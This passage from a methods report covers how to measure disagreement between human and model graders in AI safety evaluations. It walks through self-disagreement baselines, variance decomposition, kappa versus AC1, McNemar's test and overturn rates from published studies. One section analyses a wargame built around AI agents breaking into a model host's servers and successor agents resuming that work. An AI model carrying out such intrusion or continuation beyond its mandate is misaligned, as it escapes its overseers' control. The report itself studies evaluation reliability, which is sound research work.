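The first part, the mean of the two self-disagreement rates, is the baseline. The second part is the excess, which is zero only if both judges have the same probability of calling the item unsafe.

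If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, A's self-disagreement is 0.32 and B's is 0.48, for a mean of 0.40. The two judges disagree with each other with probability 0.44, which exceeds that mean by 0.04. Most of the 44% therefore comes from each judge's own inconsistency, though someone who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the judges had very different standards.

For a whole evaluation, each term is an average over the items. The excess is then the average squared gap between the judges' probabilities, not the share of items in dispute. An excess of 3 percentage points could mean that the judges always give opposite verdicts on 3% of items and have identical probabilities on the rest, or that their probabilities differ by about 17 points on every item.

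In *Reproducibility of the STARD checklist*, two human reviewers each checked medical research papers twice against a list of reporting standards. They disagreed with themselves on 17% and 18% of judgments and with each other on 19%. The baseline is the average of the first two rates, 17.5%, so only about 1.5 points of the disagreement between them came from consistent differences. Switching reviewers would have changed only slightly more verdicts than having the same reviewer repeat the check.

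#### Comparing a judge with a fixed rule

A fixed rule, such as a keyword filter, always gives the same verdict on the same text, so its self-disagreement is zero. The baseline for comparing a judge with a rule is therefore half the judge's self-disagreement. For example, suppose a rule always marks a response unsafe and a judge does so 90% of the time. The judge's self-disagreement is 18%, so the baseline is 9%. The judge disagrees with the rule 10% of the time, an excess of only 1 percentage point over the baseline.

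#### Where the baseline can mislead

The formula assumes that, for any given item, the two verdicts are independent. A sighted review breaks this assumption, so its overturn rate can fall below the baseline.

The formula also covers only the overall disagreement rate. In the example at the start of this section, the grader disagreed with itself on 2% of all responses but changed 50% of its unsafe verdicts. To get a baseline for unsafe verdicts, evaluators can rerun the first grader on the responses it flagged and count how many flags disappear. They need to do this on the same kind of sample the reviewers saw, since unstable verdicts are probably more common among disputed cases.

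Without a baseline, a grader's disagreement with itself can look like sensitivity to wording. Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, which three human annotators confirmed, and counted how many verdicts changed. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, but it also changed 6.8% when the wording stayed the same. The remaining 1.1 points above that baseline could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer verdicts in total, but its rate was 3.6 points above its own baseline.

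They subtracted only the self-disagreement rate for the original policy, but by the formula above, the baseline should be the mean of the rates for the original and reworded policies. If the rewording made a judge less consistent, their method would count some of that inconsistency as a change in the judge's standards. Rerunning the judges on the reworded policies would show whether they became less consistent.

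### Epstein's wargame experiment

Among these studies, grading procedure had the largest effect on self-disagreement in the wargame experiment mentioned in the first section, which Epstein published in October 2026.

The game is about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its seven roles include the AI lab, the investigators and a regulator, and each follows a fixed script. Players propose an action, state its chance of success and list points for and against it. An adjudicator then sets a difficulty and a modifier, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. Epstein took nine games with 42 actions each (378 in all) and had different adjudicators rule on the same actions with the same dice rolls. The players couldn't react to the new rulings, so any change in outcome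 came from the adjudicator.

There were four methods of adjudication:

| Method | How it sets the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Rigid | A rulebook converts the player's stated odds into a number |
| Semi-Rigid | A model judge starts from the rulebook's number and may adjust the ruling, giving reasons |
| Free | A model judge chooses the number itself |
| Panel | Four model judges rule freely and separately, and the median decides |

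In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the difficulty at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action passed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the difficulty at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

#### How often the judges changed their rulings

Epstein reran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 under the Semi-Rigid and Free methods about six weeks after the first runs. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed, with 95% intervals for the reruns.

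| | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% (1.3% to 4.9%) | 15.9% (12.6% to 18.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% (3.7% to 8.5%) | 13.5% (10.8% to 16.4%) |
| Baseline for comparing the two | 4.4% | 14.7% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Excess over the baseline | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |

Both judges were much steadier when they started from the rulebook's number. Copying that number can't fully explain this, because Opus was steadier than Gemini even though it kept the rulebook's difficulty in only 16% of its Semi-Rigid rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini.

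The two judges' disagreement exceeds the baseline by about 3 points under both methods. Without the baseline, they seem to disagree far more under the Free method, mostly because judges were less consistent with themselves under that method. Nine games are too few to be sure the 3-point excess is real, and a stricter calculation gives intervals that include zero for both methods.

The same reasoning applies to the software around the model. Under the Free method, 14.6% of outcomes changed when Opus ran inside an agent session instead of being called directly. But 15.9% changed between two runs of Opus in the agent session, so the 14.6% is not evidence that the software has a large effect.

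The half-rate baseline applies when comparing a judge with the rulebook. When ruling freely, Opus changed 12.4% of the rulebook's outcomes, 4.5 points above its baseline of 7.9%. Gemini changed 11.6%, 4.9 points above its baseline of 6.7%. Each judge's own random variation is therefore enough to account for more than half of its apparent departures from the rulebook.

The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes but raised the number of passes by only 8. Epstein didn't rerun the panel, so there is no baseline for how often it disagrees with itself. Taking the median of four judges should reduce random variation, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

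#### What the changes did to the conclusions

Some of the wargame's published findings depended on very few rulings. The finding that a new generation of AI agents would resume its predecessors' work depended on just 15. This happened in six of nine games under the rulebook and all nine under the panel, and the count changed in every rerun. The finding that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every adjudicator's first run and in eight games in one of the reruns. Evaluators can likewise count how many of a safety benchmark's verdicts support each headline claim.

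The experiment used a wargame exercise, not a safety benchmark, so a rubric for harmful responses might not improve a judge's consistency as much as this rulebook did. The exercise had no correct answers, and Epstein did not measure which rulings were right. A rulebook gives the same ruling every time, even if that ruling is wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a judge that always prefers the answer shown first, which would be perfectly repeatable but useless.

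The measurement also had some practical weaknesses. The baseline for the comparison with Gemini is partly a guess, because the reruns of Opus used the agent session while that comparison used direct calls. Each judge had access to its own earlier rulings in the same game, so one changed ruling may have led to others. The providers may also have updated the models during the six weeks between runs.

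### Dividing variation among items, graders and occasions

Comparing two graders at a time becomes awkward when an evaluation has several graders, prompts and repeat runs. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing in 1972, analyzes them together. It treats each verdict as the sum of several effects and estimates how much each effect contributes to the variance, or spread, of the verdicts.

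With items, graders and occasions, there are seven effects:

| Source of variation | Example in a safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Item | Every grader is more likely to call one response unsafe than another |
| Grader | One grader is stricter than the rest on everything |
| Occasion | All the graders become stricter after a training session |
| Item × grader | A chemist sees a danger in one response that a lawyer misses |
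| Item × occasion | A news story makes everyone take one threat more seriously |
| Grader × occasion | One reviewer becomes more lenient when tired |
| Residual | A grader changes a single verdict for no apparent reason |

To estimate all of these, several graders have to judge the same items several times. If each grader judges each item only once, a consistent difference of opinion about one item looks the same as a random slip. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks with model judges, so it runs each judge three times.

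These variances connect directly to disagreement rates. If we write an unsafe verdict as 1 and a safe one as 0, the squared difference between two verdicts is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. Leaving out the occasion effects for simplicity,

self-disagreement = 2 × residual

disagreement between graders = 2 × (grader + item × grader + residual)

Suppose the variances are 0.01 for grader, 0.04 for item × grader and 0.05 for the residual. Each grader then disagrees with itself 10% of the time, and two graders disagree 20% of the time. Of the extra 10 points, 2 come from differences in overall strictness and 8 from different views of particular items. Telling one grader to be more lenient could remove the 2 points, but removing the other 8 would require clearer instructions about the kinds of response the graders disagree about.

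#### Choosing what to repeat

Once evaluators have these estimates, they can predict how precise the average score would be under different designs. With *N* items, *J* graders and *R* runs, and again ignoring occasion effects,

variance of the average = item ÷ *N* + grader ÷ *J* + (item × grader) ÷ (*N* × *J*) + residual ÷ (*N* × *J* × *R*)

The grader term shrinks only when evaluators add graders, however many items they use.

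*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this approach to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three model judges graded 141 responses repeatedly, using various prompt wordings. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, differences between items for 20.8%, the interaction between item and judge for 16.7%, and the interaction between prompt and judge for 12.4%. Random variation between repeat runs accounted for less than 0.5%.

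Messing then estimated that using three judges and three prompt wordings, with no repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one prompt, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Self-disagreement often hardly matters for an average safety score, because random changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Ayyagari found that one judge changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs but picked the same top models every time. But changes don't cancel in an overturn rate, and Messing found substantial random variation in verdicts on individual responses.

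The shares of variance depend on which items the evaluators choose. Most of Messing's responses were clearly safe, and a benchmark full of borderline cases could give very different figures. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found that a common reliability score was 0.52 both for a model judge and for verdicts with no errors. The score mainly reflected the set of responses, so it was a poor measure of the judge.

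### The AI Security Institute's regression framework

The UK's AI Security Institute uses regression to separate these effects while it also compares the AI models under test. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe the framework. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, a version of it would be

log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = average + grader + AI model + item + (grader × item)

where *P* is the probability of an unsafe verdict. The grader term measures how strict each grader is overall, and the grader × item term measures whether a grader is unusually strict or lenient on a particular item. The logarithm keeps *P* between 0 and 1. It also means that the same increase in strictness has more effect on borderline cases. Adding 1 to the right-hand side raises a 50% chance of an unsafe verdict to 73%, but a 1% chance to only 2.7%.

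The framework is Bayesian, so it starts with mild assumptions about the likely size of each effect and updates them with the data. It gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. It can also treat human graders and model judges as two groups, and use data from each group to improve the estimates for members that have graded only a few items.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the regression on simulated scores from 1 to 10. In one example, human and model graders score 200 answers to four questions, and a standard measure of agreement beyond chance is below zero, which suggests that the graders barely agree. The regression shows that the humans simply give higher scores across questions, with little sign that graders differ on particular ones. Agreement rises substantially after the researchers remove each grader's average leniency from the scores.

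An overturn rate can hide the same pattern. If a strict reviewer overturns 20% of a lenient judge's verdicts, the two may still rank the responses in nearly the same order, and moving the judge's threshold could remove most of the overturns. If the grader × item effects are large instead, a new threshold won't help much. The example uses simulated data, so it shows that the method can find a pattern the researchers put there, but not how common that pattern is among real graders.

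The examples in *Skewed Score* have no term for occasion, but evaluators with repeat runs could add one to see whether a grader's strictness changes over time. They could also put each fitted probability into 2*P*(1 − *P*) to estimate how often a grader would change its verdict on that item between runs. The estimate needs real repeats to be trustworthy, because a single unsafe verdict fits a grader that would flag the response 60% of the time (a self-disagreement rate of 48%) about as well as one that would flag it 95% of the time (a rate of 9.5%).

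## Comparing overturn rates with inter-rater reliability

Papers often summarise agreement between graders in a single coefficient, usually Cohen's kappa. Such coefficients measure inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different graders give the same items the same verdicts. They can seem to contradict an overturn rate calculated from the same data, even when both are correct. In the 1,000-response table from the first section, the graders agree on 98% of responses, but the second grader overturns 50% of the first grader's unsafe verdicts. Cohen's kappa for that table is 0.49, while AC1, an alternative coefficient, is 0.98.

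### Four ways to allow for chance

Two graders will agree on some responses even if neither of them reads a word. Most coefficients correct for this with the same formula:

coefficient = (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of items on which the graders agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define *C*.

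Cohen's kappa compares two graders. Its definition of chance is that each grader hands out verdicts at random but keeps their own overall rate. If one grader calls a share *p*₁ of responses unsafe and the other a share *p*₂, then

*C* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Both graders in the table call 2% of responses unsafe. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would agree on 96.08% of responses, nearly always by both calling the response safe. They actually agree on 98%, which is 1.92 percentage points above chance. Perfect agreement would be 3.92 points above chance, so kappa is 1.92 ÷ 3.92, or 0.49.

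Fleiss' kappa allows any number of graders. *A* becomes the share of pairs of graders who agree, averaged over the items, and *C* uses one unsafe rate, *p*, pooled across all the graders:

*C* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) explains that Fleiss extended an older coefficient, Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. When two graders flag at the same rate, Fleiss' kappa and Cohen's kappa are equal. When one grader is much stricter, Fleiss' kappa is lower because it pools the graders' flag rates, which counts the difference in strictness as disagreement.

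Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool differ, regardless of grader or response. If *u* of the *n* verdicts are unsafe, it is 2*u*(*n* − *u*) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)). In the table, 40 of the 2,000 verdicts are unsafe, so the expected disagreement is 3.92%. The observed disagreement is 2%, so alpha is 0.49.

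AC1, which Gwet devised, rests on a different idea of chance. Gwet argues that graders agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that most verdicts are not guesses. A guess is modelled as a coin toss, so it produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often graders guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when verdicts split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Half of that gives

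*C* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For the table, *C* is only 3.92%, so AC1 is (98 − 3.92) ÷ (100 − 3.92), or 0.98. For *K* verdict categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives *C* as the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the categories, divided by *K* − 1.

| | What counts as chance | Graders | Missing verdicts | Ordered scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Random verdicts at each grader's own rate | Two | Drops the item | Needs the weighted version |
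| Fleiss' kappa | Random verdicts at one pooled rate | Two or more | Needs the same number of verdicts for every item | Treats scores as unordered |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Random draws from the pool of all verdicts | Two or more | Uses every item with at least two verdicts | Can count larger gaps more heavily |
| AC1 | Coin tosses on a small share of items | Two or more | Can allow for them | Needs a version called AC2 |

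When graders score harm from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced partial credit for near misses. Under one common scheme, the penalty is the square of the gap, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. The analyst chooses the scheme and should publish it, because the choice affects kappa.

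*Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* lists handling missing data as an advantage of both Gwet's coefficient and Krippendorff's alpha. This means only that they can still be calculated when some verdicts are missing. If graders abstain on the hardest responses, any of these coefficients will overstate their reliability.

### What each number answers

| Statistic | Value for the table | Question |
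|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98% | On what share of all responses do the graders agree? |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | How much better do they agree than two graders flagging at random at the same rates? |
| AC1 | 0.98 | How much do they agree if only guesses can produce chance agreement? |
| Overturn rate, unsafe verdicts | 50% | When the first grader flags a response, how often does the second disagree? |

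Raw agreement and AC1 are high because of the 970 responses that both graders call safe. Those responses add little to kappa, since random flagging would have produced nearly as many. The overturn rate for unsafe verdicts excludes them.

Kappa and that overturn rate are in fact closely related. When both graders call the same share *p* of responses unsafe, and the second grader overturns a share *o* of the first grader's unsafe verdicts,

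kappa = 1 − *o* ÷ (1 − *p*)

If unsafe verdicts are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so kappa is roughly the share of unsafe verdicts that reviewers uphold. Here kappa is 1 − 0.50 ÷ 0.98, or 0.49 again. In a safety evaluation with few unsafe verdicts, a kappa near 0.5 often means that a reviewer would overturn about half of them.

The shortcut fails when one grader flags more than the other, because kappa is the same whichever grader has authority over the other. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of a classifier with a human annotator, kappa is 0.65 either way, but the annotator would overturn 18% of the classifier's unsafe verdicts, while the classifier would overturn 44% of the annotator's.

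### High agreement with a low kappa

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti pointed out in 1990 that kappa can be low even when graders agree on almost everything. This happens when one verdict is much more common than the other. The agreement expected by chance is then so high that a few disagreements eliminate most of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Gwet gives an extreme example with 125 people whom two raters classify as positive or negative. Both raters call 118 positive. Of the remaining seven, one rater calls two negative, and the other rater calls the other five negative. They agree on 94.4% of cases, but Scott's pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. AC1 would be 0.94.

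Well-defended AI models create these conditions because nearly all of their responses are safe. Suppose two graders each have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent. Only the share of unsafe responses changes between the rows of this table.

| Truly unsafe responses | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Overturn rate, unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 10% |
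| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 34% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 70% |

Making a model safer can lower the kappa of the graders who test it, even if the graders don't change. Someone who compared kappas across these rows might therefore wrongly conclude that the graders had become careless.

Kappa also becomes very unstable when one verdict is very rare. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked model judges whether a chatbot had refused to answer questions on subjects such as finance. Each judge saw 300 responses in English and in five translations. For two of the judges, verdicts on the same response matched 99.89% of the time across languages, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00.

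A single refusal among the 1,800 verdicts would produce exactly those figures. If the judge had also marked one other response as a refusal in all six languages, the match rate would still be 99.89%, but alpha would be 0.86. A third judge gave the same verdict every time, so alpha could not be calculated. Vishnubhotla and colleagues published raw agreement alongside alpha for this reason.

*Agreement between self-reported and general practitioner-reported chronic conditions among multimorbid patients* explains that kappa can also rise when graders use the categories at different rates. Suppose two graders agree on 60 of 100 responses, and the first calls 60 unsafe. If the second calls 70 unsafe, kappa is 0.13. If the second calls only 30 unsafe, kappa is 0.26, even though the graders' standards are much further apart.

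#### An election study with 93% unanimity

In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) used the 2025 German and Dutch elections to test how chatbots describe political parties' positions. Three model judges answered yes-or-no questions about each response. The impartiality questions included whether the response praised the party's position and whether it toned down the party's language.

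Across 56,985 impartiality judgments by the panel, all three judges agreed 93.0% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.29 and AC1 was 0.95. Kappa is much lower than the other two figures because 96.6% of individual verdicts were passes. Three judges who each failed a random 3.4% of responses would be unanimous about 90% of the time, so 93.0% is only a small improvement on chance. The published figures also imply that when one judge failed a response, a given other judge also failed it only about 31% of the time.

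On a separate set of questions about faithfulness to the evidence, the judges were unanimous less often (81.9% of the time), but Fleiss' kappa was much higher, at 0.76. Verdicts on these questions split 45% to 55%, so the agreement expected by chance was far lower. The judges were more reliable on faithfulness when measured by kappa, but more reliable on impartiality when measured by AC1, which was about 0.76 for faithfulness.

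Peters and colleagues report both coefficients and say that the high pass rate makes kappa, at 0.29, understate agreement. That is a fair warning, but the AC1 of 0.95 pools five questions and hides weaker agreement on one of them. On the question about toned-down language, AC1 was 0.79 and the judges were unanimous only 76% of the time, while the other four questions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. A safety evaluation that pools violence, fraud and medical advice could hide low agreement in one category in the same way.

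### Kappa or AC1?

The best argument for AC1 is that kappa's estimate of chance agreement is implausible when graders are competent. If two careful people both call 970 responses safe, they probably agree because the responses are safe, and it seems wrong to attribute nearly all of that agreement to chance. In Gwet's model, where graders either know the answer or toss a coin, AC1 comes closer than kappa to the true level of agreement when one verdict is rare. Unlike kappa, AC1 also doesn't jump from 0 to nearly 1 because of one response.

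Some researchers now omit ordinary kappa. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) report AC1 and PABAK, a prevalence-adjusted version of kappa, for their human annotators, arguing that ordinary kappa collapses when one label dominates. With two categories, though, PABAK is 2*A* − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale, so it contains no extra information about the rare label.

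Vach and Gerke (2023) argue against AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. Their main objection is that 2*p*(1 − *p*), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is the rate at which two unrelated graders would *disagree*. In the 1,000-response table, unrelated graders would agree on 96.08% of responses, which is what kappa subtracts, and disagree on 3.92%, which is what AC1 subtracts.

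AC1 can therefore be high even when graders agree no more often than they would by chance. If two graders each flagged a random 2% of responses, AC1 would be about 0.96, close to the 0.98 for the real graders in the table, while kappa would be 0. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme example, in which two graders each give the more common verdict to 90% of items and never give the other verdict to the same item. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, but AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

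They also point out that Gwet defined the "true" level of agreement in the comparison using the same guessing model that produced AC1, so it is no surprise that AC1 came closest to it.

Kappa seems more useful than AC1 for safety work. Evaluators mostly want to know whether graders pick out the same unsafe responses, and a low kappa often correctly indicates that they don't. In Gwet's example, the raters made seven negative classifications between them and never agreed on one. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found that AC1 was very close to raw agreement when all the agreement was on one verdict, so it adds little in such cases. But Gwet is right that kappa shouldn't be compared across evaluations with very different shares of unsafe responses. The overturn rate for unsafe verdicts shouldn't be either, because it depends on that share in much the same way.

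Neither kappa nor AC1 should come with a verbal grade. Landis and Koch proposed a popular scale for kappa that labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect", but they acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. On this scale, the graders in the 1,000-response table would have moderate agreement by kappa and almost perfect agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* and Vach and Gerke say that the scale doesn't apply to AC1.

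### A study of 21 model judges

*Reliability without Validity* measured how much difference the chance correction makes in practice. It tested 21 model judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two answers. MT-Bench has human preferences for 2,391 comparisons, JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer. The table shows by how many percentage points exact agreement with the benchmarks' labels exceeded Cohen's kappa.

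| Benchmark | Average gap | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 39 | 34 to 41 |
| JudgeBench | 24 | 8 to 39 |
| RewardBench | 10 | 6 to 21 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with 85% of the human preferences on MT-Bench, but its kappa was 0.51.

The gaps between exact agreement and kappa are real, but chance explains less of them than the paper suggests. The paper equates 85% agreement, with chance agreement of one in three, to a kappa of about 0.48, but its own formula gives 0.78. The more likely reason for the rest of the gap is that exact agreement excludes every comparison that humans called a tie, while kappa includes them. Judges that rarely match the humans' ties would have a much lower kappa, but their exact agreement would not change.

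The paper also says that the gap depends on the benchmark and not the judge, which doesn't fit the range of 8 to 39 points on JudgeBench. When two answers are equally likely to be right, chance agreement is 50%, so a judge with accuracy *A* has a kappa of 2*A* − 1, and the gap is 1 − *A*, the judge's error rate. The gap is 5 points for a judge with 95% accuracy and 35 points for one with 65% accuracy. Much of the variation in the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench therefore comes from how often each judge is wrong.

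The study's evidence on validity (whether a judge measures what it is meant to measure) is stronger. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, agreed with itself most across repeated MT-Bench runs, with an alpha of 0.99. But it chose the answer in one position in about 69% of comparisons. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would have chosen that position 50% of the time. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs, and its kappa against JudgeBench's correct answers was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as repeatable and had a milder form of the same bias.

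The researchers turned off or limited some judges' reasoning, so the bias might be smaller in normal use. The general problem would remain, because neither agreement coefficients nor overturn rates can detect an error that every grader or every run shares.

### McNemar's test

Kappa also can't show whether a review makes a safety score go up or down. McNemar's test can. It uses only the items whose verdict changed, and asks whether the changes run in one direction more often than chance would explain. If *b* verdicts change to safe and *c* change to unsafe,

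test statistic = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact version of the test is better when there are few overturns. It treats each overturn as a fair coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

| | Changed to safe | Changed to unsafe | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-response example | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
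| Wan and colleagues, if the annotator overruled the classifier | 6 | 21 | 0.006 |
| *SARSteer*, if the annotators overruled the judge | 43 | 3 | below 0.001 |

In Epstein's wargame, the panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, 24 toward leniency and 16 the other way. The p-value is 0.27, so the panel's apparent leniency could easily be luck. With fewer than six overturns, the exact test can't reach the 5% level even if all of them go the same way.

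The test complements the self-disagreement rate from the previous section. When a grader judges the same items twice under the same conditions, changes in each direction are equally likely, so random inconsistency alone should produce a roughly even split. A clearly uneven split suggests that the graders apply different standards.

The test compares numbers of overturns, not overturn rates, and the two can lead to different conclusions. In the 1,000-response example, the numbers are equal but the rates are 50% and 1%. In the blind review by Timm and colleagues, success and failure labels had almost the same overturn rate, but 16 success labels were overturned and only 2 failure labels (p = 0.001), because the reviewers saw many more success labels. The review lowered the count of successful attacks, but it is not evidence that success labels were less reliable. If reviewers see only unsafe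 verdicts, every overturn must go in the same direction, so the test is meaningless.

A p-value also doesn't measure the size of the shift. For that, evaluators can divide the net change, *c* − *b*, by the number of items reviewed, *n*, and attach a margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

In *SARSteer*, using the annotators' labels would lower the share of unsafe responses in the sample by 8 percentage points, plus or minus 2.6. In the 1,000-response example, the change is zero, plus or minus 0.9 points. A margin of 0.9 points is wide when only 2% of responses are unsafe, so a p-value of 1.00 does not prove that the two graders are equally strict.

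Both calculations assume independent items, so repeated responses to one prompt require the cluster bootstrap described earlier. Zhao and colleagues used similar methods to test whether telling judges to ignore citations also made them miss real differences in quality. McNemar's test gave p-values below 0.001 for all three commercial judges. They also resampled whole pairs of answers and estimated that the strictest instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick the better answer 89 percentage points less often, with an interval of 84.5 to 93.

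### Which statistics to report together

Evaluators should always publish the two overturn rates with their intervals, in addition to the four counts of upheld and overturned verdicts recommended earlier. For two graders and two verdicts, readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and McNemar's test from those counts. Which other statistics to add depends on the purpose.

| Purpose | Add to the counts and overturn rates |
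|---|---|
| Compare two graders when neither has authority | Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and each grader's unsafe rate |
| Compare three or more graders | Raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if verdicts are missing |
| Compare scores on an ordered scale | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, with the weights |
| Find out whether review moves the safety score | Net change with its margin of error, and McNemar's test |
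| Separate different standards from random inconsistency | Each grader's self-disagreement rate |

If graders gave only a few unsafe verdicts, the counts are more informative than any coefficient. AC1 can be included as an extra, but it should always appear with either kappa or the overturn rate for unsafe verdicts.

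## Disagreement rates in published safety evaluations

Overturn rates around 40% are common in published safety evaluations, even when both graders are people. A grader is therefore not necessarily broken if reviewers would overturn 40% of its unsafe verdicts.

Many papers report only raw agreement or a kappa, neither of which is enough to calculate an overturn rate. Five recent studies give enough information to calculate it in both directions:

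- Gao tested a classifier and three small model judges on 596 responses, 270 of which a majority of three people had called harmful.
- Wan and colleagues compared automated evaluators with one human annotator on 1,040 responses from two older Llama models.
- *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) had two people and a Gemini model label the same 1,050 pairs of requests and responses.
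- *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used a judge based on a DeepSeek model to relabel 400 responses from a safety-trained model. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had labelled them first.
- Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B label 6,400 responses from 16 small language models as harmful, safe or ambiguous.

The two people in the third study disagreed on 78 pairs. The first flagged 161 pairs and the second flagged 103, a difference of 58. The first therefore flagged 68 pairs that the second called safe, and the second flagged 10 that the first called safe, because 68 + 10 = 78 and 68 − 10 = 58.

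None of these studies let the second grader overrule the first, so the table shows how many verdicts the second grader would have changed. The table identifies each study by its number of responses. The last row counts ambiguous verdicts as safe.

| First grader | Second grader | Responses | Agreement | Unsafe verdicts changed | Safe verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Three people | 596 | 90% | 52 of 315 (17%) | 7 of 281 (2.5%) |
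| Phi-3.5-mini | Three people | 596 | 77% | 41 of 216 (19%) | 95 of 380 (25%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three people | 596 | 62% | 3 of 50 (6%) | 223 of 546 (41%) |
| HarmBench classifier | One person | 1,040 | 97% | 6 of 33 (18%) | 21 of 1,007 (2.1%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | One person | 1,040 | 98% | 20 of 65 (31%) | 3 of 975 (0.3%) |
| Keyword rule | One person | 1,040 | 97% | 27 of 68 (40%) | 7 of 972 (0.7%) |
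| OpenAI's moderation classifier | One person | 1,040 | 92% | 45 of 58 (78%) | 35 of 982 (3.6%) |
| Gemini | First person | 1,050 | 95% | 25 of 163 (15%) | 23 of 887 (2.6%) |
| Gemini | Second person | 1,050 | 93% | 69 of 163 (42%) | 9 of 887 (1.0%) |
| First person | Second person | 1,050 | 93% | 68 of 161 (42%) | 10 of 889 (1.1%) |
| Llama Guard | DeepSeek | 400 | 90% | 26 of 62 (42%) | 13 of 338 (3.8%) |
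| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | 6,400 | 85% | 198 of 432 (46%) | 763 of 5,968 (13%) |

Unsafe verdicts were a small minority in all of these studies except Gao's. The second grader usually changed between 15% and 46% of the unsafe verdicts and less than 4% of the safe ones. An overturn rate of 40% for unsafe verdicts would therefore be unremarkable in a similar evaluation, while 78% would be a warning sign. The rate reached 78% for OpenAI's moderation classifier, partly because the classifier reads the response without the request and flags refusals that mention bombs.

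As in the previous section, raw agreement hides the difference. The moderation classifier agreed with the annotator on 92% of responses, about as often as the two people in the third study agreed with each other. Easy responses account for most of that agreement. Wan and colleagues' eight evaluators unanimously called 918 of the 1,040 responses safe and 10 unsafe. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator called harmful.

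The pattern reverses when most responses are harmful. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that can search for information, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 400 outputs, and each rated almost 80% of them harmful. The published percentages imply that Gemini would have changed about 6% of GPT-4o's harmful verdicts and about a quarter of its safe ones. The 15% to 46% range is therefore a guide only where harmful responses are rare.

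### The same grader on different responses

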